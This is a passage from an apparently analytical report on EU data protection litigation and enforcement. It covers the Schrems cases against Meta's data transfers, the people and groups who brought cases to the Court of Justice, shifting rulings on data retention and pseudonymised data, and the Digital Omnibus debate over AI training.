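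On 12 May 2023 the Irish authority, now called the Data Protection Commission, fined Meta €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend the transfers. The Data Protection Commission (2023) considered that anything beyond a suspension would go further than was "appropriate, proportionate and necessary". Meta said it would appeal, according to JURIST's *Ireland issue €1.2B fine against Meta Ireland* (2023). The fine, the first large penalty in the dispute, came nine years and ten months after Schrems's first complaint.

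Even then, Meta did not have to keep European data in Europe. Its deadline to stop the transfers was 12 October 2023, according to the law firm Matheson's *EU-US Data Transfers Back in the Spotlight Following Record €1.2bn Fine* (2023). On 10 July, almost three years after *Schrems II*, the Commission adopted a third adequacy decision, the Data Privacy Framework, which Meta could use to continue them. Schrems mostly won over ten years of litigation, but he does not seem to have interrupted Facebook's transfers at any point.

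### Where the ten years went

| Period | Where the dispute was | Months |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 – July 2014 | Irish authority, then High Court | 13 |
| July 2014 – October 2015 | Court of Justice | 14 |
| October 2015 – May 2016 | High Court, then Irish authority | 8 |
| May 2016 – May 2018 | High Court | 23 |
| May 2018 – July 2020 | Court of Justice | 26 |
| July 2020 – May 2023 | Irish authority, including the court stay and the dispute among regulators | 34 |

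The two references spent about 40 of these 118 months, or a third, at the Court of Justice. The second took 26 months, while the average for references in 2025 was under 17, so the Court could have been quicker. But even if it had answered both on the day they arrived, Schrems would still have waited six and a half years for a penalty.

Some of the time spent in Ireland was justified. The High Court took 16 months to make its findings about American surveillance, and the judges in Luxembourg relied on them. Meta was also entitled to challenge the inquiry. The delay after *Schrems II* is the hardest to defend, because the law was fairly clear by then and the authority still took almost three years to apply it to the company named in the judgment.

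### Latombe's shortcut

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, bypassed regulators and national courts by asking the General Court to annul the Data Privacy Framework in September 2023, two months after the Commission adopted it. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, after two years, which was quicker than either *Schrems* case. Latombe also got a ruling on the substance, which Digital Rights Ireland had failed to get against the Privacy Shield. Nash (2025) explains in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that the judges did not decide whether he had standing.

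The new framework rests on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and led to a Data Protection Review Court whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies. Latombe argued that the review court was not independent of the executive. The General Court disagreed, partly because the attorney general must consult a bipartisan oversight board before appointing the review court's members. Latombe also argued that agencies should need permission before they collect data in bulk. The General Court held that *Schrems II* did not require this and that review afterwards was enough. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, finds this less demanding than the Court of Justice's case law.

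Another disadvantage of the direct route was that judges in an annulment action assess a decision as things stood when the Commission adopted it, in this case in July 2023. By the time they ruled, President Trump had dismissed the oversight board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. The judges could not take into account that a safeguard they were relying on had largely stopped working. A reference from a national court would let the Court of Justice consider later events, as it did when it examined the Privacy Shield in a case that began before the Privacy Shield was adopted.

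Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds: the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, that court's lack of a basis in legislation, bulk collection without prior authorisation, and the president's power to update the purposes of bulk collection in secret. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

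By then there was a new ground for challenging the framework. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The agency enforces companies' promises under the framework. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and the European Commission's decision on the framework refers to the agency 259 times, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). The European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to review the framework. Officials on both sides replied that the ruling makes no practical difference, and a European Commission official added that it mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. Rath (2026) reported in *Datentransfers in die USA* that Schrems announced a new challenge in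 July, but he had not filed it by mid-November, according to Duball. More than 3,700 organisations now use the framework. If the Court of Justice struck it down in mid-2027, it would have lasted as long as the Privacy Shield did.

### How long ordinary complaints take

Most complaints never reach the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, so the speed of the authorities matters more for them. The fullest figures come from noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded. In *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023), noyb counted more than 800 of its own cases, of which 85.9% were undecided in May 2023. More than 58% had waited over 18 months, and only 3.9% had ended with an authority deciding the legal question. These figures probably overstate the typical delay, because noyb tends to pick difficult opponents and had filed several hundred near-identical complaints about cookie banners. It also wants stricter enforcement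 and has an interest in making the authorities look bad. Still, 18 months without a decision is slow, and some complaints took far longer. noyb filed its "forced consent" complaints on the day the GDPR began to apply, and three years and eight months later the Irish authority had made no final decision on them (noyb, 2022).

The *Schrems II* ruling, from the EU's highest court, did not speed up later complaints much. A month after the ruling, noyb filed 101 complaints against websites that were still sending visitors' data to Google or Facebook in the United States. Three years later, 73 were still pending and nine had succeeded, according to noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023). In ten more cases the authority stopped investigating, mostly because the website had stopped using the Google or Facebook tool.

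In 2025 EU legislators responded with a regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (the GDPR). The new regulation covers complaints and investigations that concern more than one member state. The lead authority, normally the one in the country of the company's European headquarters, must send its counterparts a draft decision within 15 months of confirming that it is in charge, or within 12 months in simple cases. It can extend the 15-month deadline once, by up to a year, in exceptionally complex cases.

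The deadlines are fairly soft, because a late decision is still valid and the regulation sets no penalty for the authority. But a court deciding whether an authority has neglected a complaint must take the missed deadline into account. If the lead authority also misses an extended deadline, another authority that has warned of an urgent need to act may take provisional measures in its own country. The new rules apply only to cases that begin after 2 April 2027 (*GDPR Procedural Regulation*, by the law firm Matheson), so they will not help complaints that are already waiting.

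The new limits would not have brought Meta's fine much sooner either, because the Irish authority produced its draft less than 14 months after the High Court lifted its stay, which is within the new limit. The regulation should help most where an authority leaves a complaint untouched for years, but it does not shorten the litigation that follows a decision.

### Legislation was slow too

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. Legislators adopted it in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018, six years and four months after the proposal. *Schrems I* took little more than a third of that time. The regulation meant to speed up GDPR enforcement will have taken almost four years from proposal to application. The slowness of litigation is therefore a reason to prefer a new statute only if the statute is likely to be faster.

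But this comparison is too favorable to the courts, because the GDPR rewrote an entire field of law, whereas each *Schrems* ruling settled a few questions under an existing statute. When a statute is new, the time needed to pass it adds to the time needed to litigate it. The first ruling on Article 22 of the GDPR, in *SCHUFA*, came almost twelve years after the Commission proposed the regulation.

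Delay is also a bigger problem when the product changes quickly. Facebook sent data to the United States in much the same way throughout the dispute, so a ruling on a complaint from 2013 was still relevant in 2020. A frontier AI developer may replace its models several times in the 27 months that *Schrems I* took, and American copyright suits over AI training have already outlasted some of the models they were first about. A case that took as long could still change how a developer gathers its training data, but it would come far too late to stop the release of a dangerous model unless the court ordered interim measures.

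## Who brought the data protection cases, and with what resources?

Max Schrems kept a dispute going for ten years, which few people could do. Many of the people behind the data protection rulings went to court once, over a problem of their own, and relied on regulators, judges or associations for much of the work. Courts can define an AI developer's duties only if somebody brings them a suitable case, so it matters how much money and expertise the data protection cases took.

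### Ten years of judgments

*Mapping data protection legal mobilization before the CJEU* (Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) is the first systematic count of who was behind these cases. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou searched the Court of Justice's database for data protection judgments from 2014 to 2023 and found 78, leaving out orders, Opinions and everything from the General Court. They then looked for "legal mobilisation", which they define in much the same way as strategic litigation. They first kept any case that met some of their criteria, such as a collective aim or a background of campaigning. They then dropped cases that individuals had brought for their own benefit, unless the judgment had an impact beyond the claimant or there was other evidence of a campaign.

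That left 25 cases (32%), all of which reached the Court as preliminary references. Individuals brought 12 of them (48%), and Schrems alone brought three (12%). Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou say 36% were aimed at large technology platforms, but their footnotes name ten such cases, which would be 40%. Consumer associations, a competition authority or a staff committee took part in four cases (16%), three of which were also aimed at platforms.

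We can't learn from the study how often strategic litigation works, because it covers only cases that reached the EU Court of Justice. It leaves out those that national judges declined to refer or that claimants dropped. Judgments also rarely identify who helped a claimant behind the scenes. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou checked press and academic accounts to fill this gap, but they may still have counted some organised campaigns as the work of individuals. Because they used impact as a criterion, a case could also qualify on the basis of its later effects. They count Mario Costeja González's complaint about Google as mobilisation, but it might fail van der Pas's test, which depends on what the litigant intended.

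### One-time and repeat litigants

In 1974 the American legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", such as accident victims, who go to court only occasionally, from "repeat players", such as insurance companies, who do so all the time. Repeat players know the procedure, and their opponents take their threats seriously. They also care more about the rule a case produces than about the sum at stake, so they can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to set a favourable precedent.

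Costeja González, who wanted Google to stop showing links to two old auction notices, is one of Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou's one-shotters. Google had much more at stake, because anyone else could make the same demand, and on Galanter's theory it should have had the advantage. But Costeja González also had a repeat player on his side, Spain's data protection authority, which had ordered Google to remove the links and defended that order in court. Google could have avoided an EU-wide precedent by complying with the order.

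Schrems began as a student complaining about his own data and became a repeat litigant. After Safe Harbour was struck down, he rewrote his complaint to challenge the next legal basis for the transfers, which only makes sense for someone who wants to change the rule. Three judgments in ten years is not many, though, and one-time litigants won some rulings that matter just as much. The woman in *SCHUFA*, the case on automated credit scoring, went to court after a lender refused her a loan, and a campaign planning test cases on AI might never have found her.

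### noyb

Schrems founded noyb, short for "none of your business", in Vienna in 2017. For a 2024 article, Terpan and Saurugger, two French scholars of EU law and politics, counted 23 staff, including 13 lawyers. That is a small team compared with the legal departments of the companies it challenges. According to noyb, its money comes from 5,250 supporting members, institutional members and individual donors.

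noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) divides its enforcement work into complaints and lawsuits. That year's projects included complaints about credit agencies in Germany and Austria, and about AI at Meta, Twitter and OpenAI. Complaints suit a small organisation because the authority has to do the investigating. The drawback is that noyb then depends on how well funded the authority is. Austria's imposed 62 fines in 2024 and received 3,813 complaints, according to noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA*. Plenty of complaints don't deserve a fine, so the ratio exaggerates the problem, but the authority itself had announced that it would do less because of budget cuts.

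*Beyond EU Law Heroes*, an article in the German Law Journal, argues that no legal order should rely on the "heroism of its citizens" to keep it in check. This objection applies quite well to data transfers, where one man's persistence ended two agreements the European Commission had defended, but less well to data protection as a whole, because other people and public bodies brought most of the cases.

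### Authorities, judges and consumer associations

Data protection authorities took part in many of the 25 cases, in different roles. The Irish authority sued Facebook and Schrems to have a question referred to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and a German one intervened when a consumer association sued an online clothes shop over Facebook's "Like" button. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou describe the authorities as repeat players who lend individuals their expertise. This is true of the Spanish authority, but the woman in *SCHUFA* had to sue the authority that rejected her complaint, and so did Schrems in his first case. Even an authority that rejects a complaint is useful to a litigant, because a court can review the rejection.

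A national judge had to agree to refer each of the 25 cases to the Court of Justice. Federico Mancini, a judge at that court, wrote in 1989 that national courts were "indirectly responsible for the boldest judgments the Court has made". Campaigners have no control over whether a judge refers a case, as van der Pas points out in *'The Police Car Just Isn't Fast Enough'*, but some judges do listen to them. An Irish judge referred a question at the request of Digital Rights Ireland, which led the Court of Justice in 2014 to strike down the EU law on storing telephone records. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, also asked for a reference in a case about police data.

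Consumer associations can sometimes sue without first finding a victim. Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, a person can ask a non-profit organisation to act for them. Article 80(2) lets member states allow such organisations to act without anyone's instructions. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Meta on this basis, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether the federation could do so. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that it could, and that it only had to claim that the data processing was liable to affect people's rights, not prove that anyone had suffered harm. Digital Rights Ireland had lost its action against the Privacy Shield partly because EU law does not generally allow actions in the public interest. Article 80(2) lets member states allow such actions against companies in their own courts.

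The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 requires every member state to let approved organisations, called qualified entities, bring representative actions for an injunction, compensation or both, as noyb's *Collective Redress* explains. If a company owed each of a million users €100, few would sue alone, but a joint claim would be worth €100 million. An American law firm would take such a case for a share of the award. Under the directive, only non-profit organisations can bring one, according to Arnold & Porter's *Privacy Rights Group NOYB Now Qualified To Bring Collective Redress Actions* (2024).

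Ireland approved noyb as a qualified entity in October 2024, a little over four months after it applied, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Designation as a Qualified Entity* (2024). Austria followed in December, and noyb can now sue in any member state. It chose Austria because it is based there and Ireland because many American companies are based there, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Collective action now a credible litigation risk in the EU*. The first three organisations Ireland approved all work on privacy or digital rights, as reported in McCann FitzGerald's *Digital Rights Ireland designated as Ireland's third qualified entity*.

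The directive had led to little litigation anywhere by December 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Privacy Watchdog Noyb Primed to Pursue US-Style Class Actions* (2024). Austria implemented it almost two years late, according to the APPLIED project's *Country Report* (2024). Ireland's first case under its new law came in the first half of 2025, according to Mondaq's *Representative Actions in Ireland* (2025). Groups can only use the right to bring collective claims if they can afford to run the case, and noyb expects such claims to strain its own organisation and resources.

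### Why did Schrems win?

In *Explaining the Success of Litigation Strategies in the Schrems Cases*, Terpan and Saurugger ask why the Court of Justice struck down arrangements that the Commission, the US government and many companies supported. They propose five factors: actors, instruments, processes, context and legitimacy. They don't think Schrems's boldness is enough to explain the outcome, since many bold and expert activists lose. They also don't accept that the judges simply applied the law, because the judges could have read it differently.

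The organisations involved had made litigation central to their work. Digital Rights Ireland joined Schrems's first case, the American privacy group EPIC joined the second, and at least 71 organisations publicly took his side. The legal arguments were strong because Schrems could set the Charter and data protection law against largely political assurances from Washington. Success also encouraged more litigation. The Court had shown in *Google Spain* and *Digital Rights Ireland* that it took privacy seriously, and Schrems's first win made a second win seem achievable.

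The context was Edward Snowden's revelations and, later, the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data to influence voters. Le Monde mentioned Snowden 929 times between 2013 and 2015. In a 2015 EU survey, 69% of respondents worried that authorities and companies might use their information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Terpan and Saurugger suggest that the Court wanted public legitimacy and so defended citizens even against their own governments.

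Terpan and Saurugger say they cannot prove the last two factors, because the judges deliberate in secret. Public interest in the legal dispute itself was also fairly low. Le Monde mentioned Safe Harbour only 39 times in the same period, and Corriere della Sera seven times. The legal arguments are the best-supported factor because they appear in the judgments.

More seriously, the theory rests on two victories. Digital Rights Ireland's action against the Privacy Shield had an experienced litigant, the same precedents and much the same public mood, but the General Court dismissed it in 2017 for lack of standing. Terpan and Saurugger write that this case ended only after *Schrems II* had made it pointless, which may be why they leave the choice of procedure out of their five factors. Procedure probably belongs among them, because a court doesn't consider the merits of a case if the litigant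 lacks standing.

### Whose problems did the Court hear about?

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou consider the litigation successful overall but "elitist in its objectives, problems and actors". They argue that it served the majority, dealt with individual rather than collective harms and left out marginalised people.

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou's main example of serving the majority is surveillance, the subject of eight of the 25 cases. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that governments may not make telecoms companies store everyone's communications records, but may require targeted storage, such as in a particular geographical area. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou fear that this protects the "innocent" majority while treating the residents of disadvantaged areas as suspects by default. The worry is reasonable, though they give no example of a government using the exception this way. The older laws had also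 covered those residents, along with everyone else, so the ruling took no protection away from them.

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou's complaint about collective harms is weaker. Their closest example of a collective case followed a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency that exposed the data of more than six million people. Several hundred of them sued, and in one claim, for about €510, a Bulgarian court referred questions to the Court of Justice. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou regret that the Court did not award the money, but in a preliminary reference the national court always decides the award. Their own table also lists 11,130 applicants in an Austrian case that the Court joined to *Digital Rights Ireland*, as well as the suits by consumer associations.

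The Court of Justice was partly responsible for the shortage of collective cases. When Schrems tried to bring a class action against Facebook in Austria, the Court ruled in 2018 that he could sue there only for himself. Cases about harm to a particular group also seem to be missing. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou mention a claim in London that the gay dating app Grindr shared users' HIV status with advertisers, but nothing similar had reached the Court of Justice.

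Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou find only one case about marginalised people, in which asylum seekers in the Netherlands asked for the documents explaining the decisions on their residence permits. The Court held in 2014 that they could see the personal data in those documents but had no right to the legal analysis. The criticism is fair for migrants but less convincing for poor people, whom Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou also describe as almost entirely absent. The 25 cases include those of a woman who could not get a loan and a man whose property had gone to auction over social security debts. The ruling on how long credit agencies may keep insolvency records is not among the 25, although it helped people who had just emerged from bankruptcy. The coding may explain part of the gap, because it excluded cases that seemed to benefit only the claimant, and people without an organisation behind them are more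 likely to bring such cases.

### Cases that stop before a court sees them

Other cases never start. In *Climbing a Wall*, Palmiotto and Ozkul studied five attempts to challenge automated systems that Germany, Greece and the United Kingdom used on migrants and asylum seekers, and interviewed three people who had worked on them. The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

The hardest part of bringing these cases was finding out what the systems did. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, asked the migration ministry whether it had assessed the risks of two surveillance systems for asylum seekers' camps, and the ministry never replied. A lawyer at the British charity Privacy International said each of its freedom of information requests to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, took about a year or longer. When officials refused requests, they cited national security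 or commercial interests.

Data protection law helped when an affected person was willing to use it. Migrants whom the Home Office had fitted with GPS ankle tags asked for their data and received spreadsheets covering months of their movements. Privacy International went through one man's spreadsheet with him, point by point, and found errors. The right to an explanation of automated decisions was much less useful. The Home Office had a tool that recommended who should wear a tag, but denied using it in the cases that went to court.

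Campaigners also needed technical expertise. Privacy International's technologists bought similar tags and tested them for months. In Germany, the legal organisation GFF worked with Anna Biselli, a journalist and computer scientist who had already sent the asylum office many information requests about how it analysed applicants' phones.

Many asylum seekers were afraid to speak even anonymously, so claimants were hard to find. GFF found three and sued in Hanover, Berlin and Stuttgart. When the Berlin court ruled in its favour in 2021 and allowed a direct appeal to Germany's highest administrative court, GFF paused the other two cases. The highest court ruled in February 2023 that the office's routine analysis of phones was unlawful. In Greece, where the asylum seekers were in effect locked up, Homo Digitalis complained to the data protection authority instead. More than two years later, the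 authority fined the ministry €175,000.

Palmiotto and Ozkul chose cases that an organisation was already pursuing, so their study shows how much work the early stages take but not how many cases end there. The fear of deportation is specific to migrants, but secrecy is likely to be as big an obstacle for someone who wants to sue a frontier AI developer, because the developer holds most of the technical evidence and can claim that it is commercially sensitive.

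When people with tags went to court, the Home Office promptly removed the tags, so several early cases never reached a hearing. This tactic is consistent with Galanter's account. Privacy International gave evidence in later cases and also complained to the UK's data protection authority, which could examine the whole scheme. In March 2024 the authority found widespread breaches of data protection law and ordered changes. An AI developer could end an individual's lawsuit just as easily, by settling it or fixing the specific problem they complained about, but a regulator can continue its investigation after the complainant drops out.

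## Were the rulings predictable, and were they obeyed?

Companies' lawyers sometimes struggled to work out what data protection law required, because the Court of Justice changed its position. In one area, the storage of telephone and internet records, several governments also kept requiring what the judges had forbidden.

### How often the judges departed from the Opinion

One rough way to measure predictability is to compare judgments with the Opinions that Advocates General publish beforehand. An Advocate General has read the same arguments as the judges and usually writes only a few months before they rule. If the Advocate General reaches a different answer from the judges, a company's lawyer could hardly have predicted theirs with confidence years earlier.

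Researchers have found that the Court agreed with its Advocates General more often than the commonly quoted figure of about 80%. *An Econometric Analysis of the Influence of the Advocate General* (Arrebola, Mauricio and Jiménez Portilla, 2016) lists earlier results of 88% of cases in six months of 1996, 86% of legal issues between 1960 and 1999, and 91% of infringement cases against member states between 1961 and 1977. The legal news service Out-Law admitted in *How often does the ECJ follow Advocates General?* that it had long repeated the 80% figure without checking it.

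When the Court agrees with its Advocate General, the judges may have been persuaded by the Opinion, or the law may have been clear. Arrebola and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using 285 actions for annulment from 1994 to 2014, controlling for factors such as who had sued and which Advocate General wrote the Opinion. They estimate that the Court was about 67% more likely to annul an act if the Advocate General recommended annulment. If Opinions sway the judges that much, rulings were harder to predict before the Opinion came out than the agreement rates suggest.

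None of these percentages is for preliminary references alone, though nearly all the important data protection cases reached the Court that way. Arrebola and colleagues excluded references because one reference can contain several questions, and the judges may agree with the Advocate General on only some of them.

The judges clearly disagreed with their Advocates General in some of the best-known data protection cases. In *Google Spain*, they rejected the Advocate General's view that Google was generally not responsible for data on other people's pages. He had also advised that the Directive contained no general right to be forgotten, but the judges gave Costeja González most of what he wanted. In *Schrems II*, the Advocate General thought the Court did not need to rule on the Privacy Shield, but seven months later the judges struck it down. They agreed with their Advocates General on the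 main points of *Schrems I* and *SCHUFA*. Famous cases are a biased sample, since surprising rulings are more likely to become famous.

### Telephone records: four rulings in ten years

In 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London, EU legislators made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said.

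The Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive in April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*. A careful lawyer could have predicted this, because constitutional courts in Romania, Germany and the Czech Republic had already struck down the national laws that implemented it. The Advocate General also thought the Directive breached the Charter, but he wanted to keep it in force until legislators had time to act. The Court did not allow that delay. In May 2013, it had ordered Sweden to pay €3 million for implementing the Directive too late.

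It was much harder to tell what the ruling meant for national retention laws, which did not lapse with the Directive. The judges had objected that the Directive covered people with no link to crime and that it put too few limits on access, storage periods and security. A lawyer could read these objections as a ban on storing everyone's records or as a list of safeguards that a better law could include.

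The Swedish telecoms company Tele2 took the stricter view and stopped storing the records within a week. Sweden's telecoms regulator ordered it to start again, and Tele2 sued. The case went to Luxembourg together with a British one, and the Advocate General preferred the more lenient reading. But in December 2016 the judges held in *Tele2 and Watson* that governments may not require general storage to fight crime, however serious. This confirmed Tele2's reading of the 2014 ruling after two and a half years of litigation.

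Governments then argued that EU law did not apply to national security, because the EU treaties leave it to each member state. The judges rejected this argument in October 2020, in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, because the laws in question imposed obligations on private companies. But they let governments require general storage for a limited period in response to a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. They also allowed general storage of IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, to fight serious crime. The security exception was at least compatible with the 2016 ruling, which had been about crime. The exception for IP addresses was harder to foresee, since the judges had not distinguished them from other records in 2016.

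In April 2024 the judges relaxed the rule on IP addresses again, in a case about France's warnings to people who share pirated films and music. In 2020 they had treated storing everyone's IP addresses as a serious interference with privacy. Now they held that the interference is not necessarily serious if companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data, so a government may require such storage to fight any kind of offence.

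| Ruling | What the Advocate General advised | What the judges decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Directive invalid, but keep it in force for a while | Invalid at once |
| *Tele2 and Watson* (2016) | General storage allowed with strict safeguards | No general storage to fight crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | General storage only in something close to an emergency | Allowed during a serious threat to national security; IP addresses also for serious crime |
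| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | IP addresses for offences that police cannot otherwise solve | IP addresses for any offence, if stored separately |

The Advocate General in the 2024 case openly asked the judges to adjust their case law. Readers of his Opinion knew a change was possible, but the earlier judgments gave little sign of it. Over the ten years, the Court first became stricter than many governments expected, then more lenient than campaigners had hoped. A telecoms company that had deleted its IP address logs to comply with the 2016 ruling might have had to start storing them again.

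Police and prosecutors had relied on the old laws too. An Irish jury convicted Graham Dwyer of murder in 2015, partly on location data that phone companies had stored under Ireland's version of the Directive. Dwyer challenged the Irish law, and in April 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that it was incompatible with EU law but left Irish courts to decide whether the evidence was still admissible. Ireland's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in July 2024, after nine years of uncertainty.

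### Governments that kept the records anyway

In 2017 Privacy International examined the retention laws of 21 member states and found that none complied with the Court's rulings. The charity was not neutral, since it had itself challenged such laws in court, but some governments largely admitted the problem. Denmark's justice minister conceded that year that the Danish rules went too far, yet Denmark kept them until 2022.

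France resisted in a more sophisticated way. After the 2020 ruling, the government asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to disregard it, arguing that the EU's judges had exceeded their powers. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État refused, but it accepted that terrorism was a serious enough threat to justify general storage of records for a year, provided that the government reviewed the threat regularly. It also let the police use records stored for national security to investigate serious crime. A year later, in Dwyer's case, the Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from the Danish government, because otherwise the limits on storing records to fight crime would have little effect.

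Belgian judges followed the Court of Justice more closely than Belgian legislators did. The Constitutional Court struck down data retention laws in 2015 and 2021, and parliament passed a new one each time. The 2022 version requires storage in districts where the rate of serious crime is high enough. This follows the Court of Justice's suggestion of geographical targeting but can cover a large part of the country. In Germany, by contrast, the telecoms regulator stopped enforcing the retention law in 2017, after a court in Münster found that it breached EU law. The highest administrative court confirmed the breach in 2023.

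The Court of Justice can do little on its own about a reluctant government. The Commission can sue member states that break EU law, but it does not seem to have sued any for keeping these laws. A new ruling therefore usually depended on another private litigant and another national judge.

These cases are a poor guide to whether companies would obey a ruling about AI, because the governments were defending their own powers. A telecoms company will usually follow a national order backed by fines, even if it conflicts with a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice. An AI developer would rarely have a conflicting national order as an excuse, unless a government wanted to use the disputed system itself, for example in policing.

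### When does coded information stop being personal?

Personal data has to be about an identified or "identifiable" person, but legislators did not make clear who has to be able to identify that person. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sends the file to a researcher, the hospital can still identify the patients, but the researcher may not be able to.

The preamble to the 1995 Directive referred to the means of identifying a person that are "likely reasonably to be used" by the controller or by anyone else. On a strict reading, information is personal for everyone if anyone can link it to a name, while on a relative reading it is personal only for a holder who can realistically make that link.

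Patrick Breyer, a German privacy campaigner and politician, sued the German government because its websites stored visitors' IP addresses. The government could not identify a visitor from the address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. In *Breyer* (2016) the Court of Justice held that the address was personal data for the website's operator if the operator could legally get the provider's information. German law seemed to allow this, since an operator could go to the authorities after a cyberattack. The address would not be personal data if identifying the visitor was illegal or took a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

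The outcome was fairly predictable, because regulators had long treated IP addresses as personal data and the Advocate General agreed. The reasoning was more surprising, because the judges adopted the relative test but applied it so generously that Breyer's side won. Many data protection authorities kept treating coded data as personal for everyone who received it, and the GDPR's preamble gave them some support.

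The next important case arose from the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Five people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, agreed in 2020.

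The General Court annulled that decision in April 2023 because the EDPS had not checked whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. McCann FitzGerald describe the ruling as the first to hold explicitly that coded data can be personal for the organisation that collected it and anonymous for a recipient that cannot re-identify anyone. But the Court also held that the duty to tell people about recipients depends on what the collecting organisation knows. The SRB could identify the people who had commented, so it should have told them Deloitte was a recipient, even if the comments were anonymous in Deloitte's hands.

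A lawyer who had read *Breyer* closely could have predicted the relative test. The ruling on notices was harder to predict, because the General Court had reached a different result two years earlier. A company that had followed the General Court and stopped mentioning the recipients of coded data in its notices was breaking the law. A company that had followed the stricter regulators was safe, but may have paid for contracts and safeguards that some recipients did not need.

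### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, two months after *EDPS v SRB*, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and several other digital laws. Its *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) presents the changes as "technical amendments" that would make compliance cheaper.

The Commission wanted to add three sentences to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. It would not be personal for an organisation that had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. It also would not become personal for that organisation because a later recipient might have such means. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when coded data stops being personal.

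The proposal had two main provisions on AI. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on their legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop and operate AI, subject to conditions including an unconditional right to object. The other provision would have created an exception for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that remains in a dataset or model despite a company's efforts to keep it out.

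Supporters argued that the new definition only wrote down what judges had already decided. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, from the law firm Kennedys, describes it as consistent with *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*, and *EU Digital Omnibus*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes the wording as nothing new. But in February 2026 two European regulators, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the EDPS, urged legislators to reject the definition because it would "clearly go beyond" the case law, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*.

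The first two sentences follow the case law fairly closely, but the regulators have a better case against the third. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number can indirectly be personal data for a carmaker that gives it to someone who can link it to the owner. Under the Commission's wording, a company could more easily ignore what later recipients might do.

Governments sided with the regulators on the definition. By early 2026, a draft in the Council, where governments negotiate EU legislation, had removed the change, along with the Commission's proposed power over coded data. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed these deletions. Business groups did not, and the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the reform had taken a step in entirely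 the wrong direction.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note by the country then chairing the negotiations, proposed replacing the new definition with an article under which the EDPB would be asked for an opinion on how to apply *EDPS v SRB*. The opinion would not bind companies directly. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised this approach because most of what was left of the reform had moved into the preamble and the regulators' guidance.

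The article on AI training changed more often. The April note dropped it because data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers could sometimes rely on legitimate interests. It added that the GDPR applies equally to all technologies, and that an unconditional right to object might be technically difficult to honour in an AI model. The article was still missing in June but returned in the position that governments agreed on 21 October 2026.

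Campaigners and other commentators disagree about what the restored article would do. In noyb's *AI*, a statement published two days after the deal, Max Schrems called it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb says companies would automatically have an overriding interest in using personal data for AI, including old posts by people who have never been their customers. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), in the German outlet Netzpolitik, describes a narrower change, in which the GDPR's existing rule on legitimate interests remains the legal basis and people keep a right to object. noyb acknowledges that the text refers to that right, though it applies only in specific cases. The most important question is whether a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. If the article removed that step, someone would almost certainly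 challenge it under the Charter.

Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb counts Germany among its supporters. Germany's objections were partly about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so even if it voted against the whole package, it may not have opposed the AI article.

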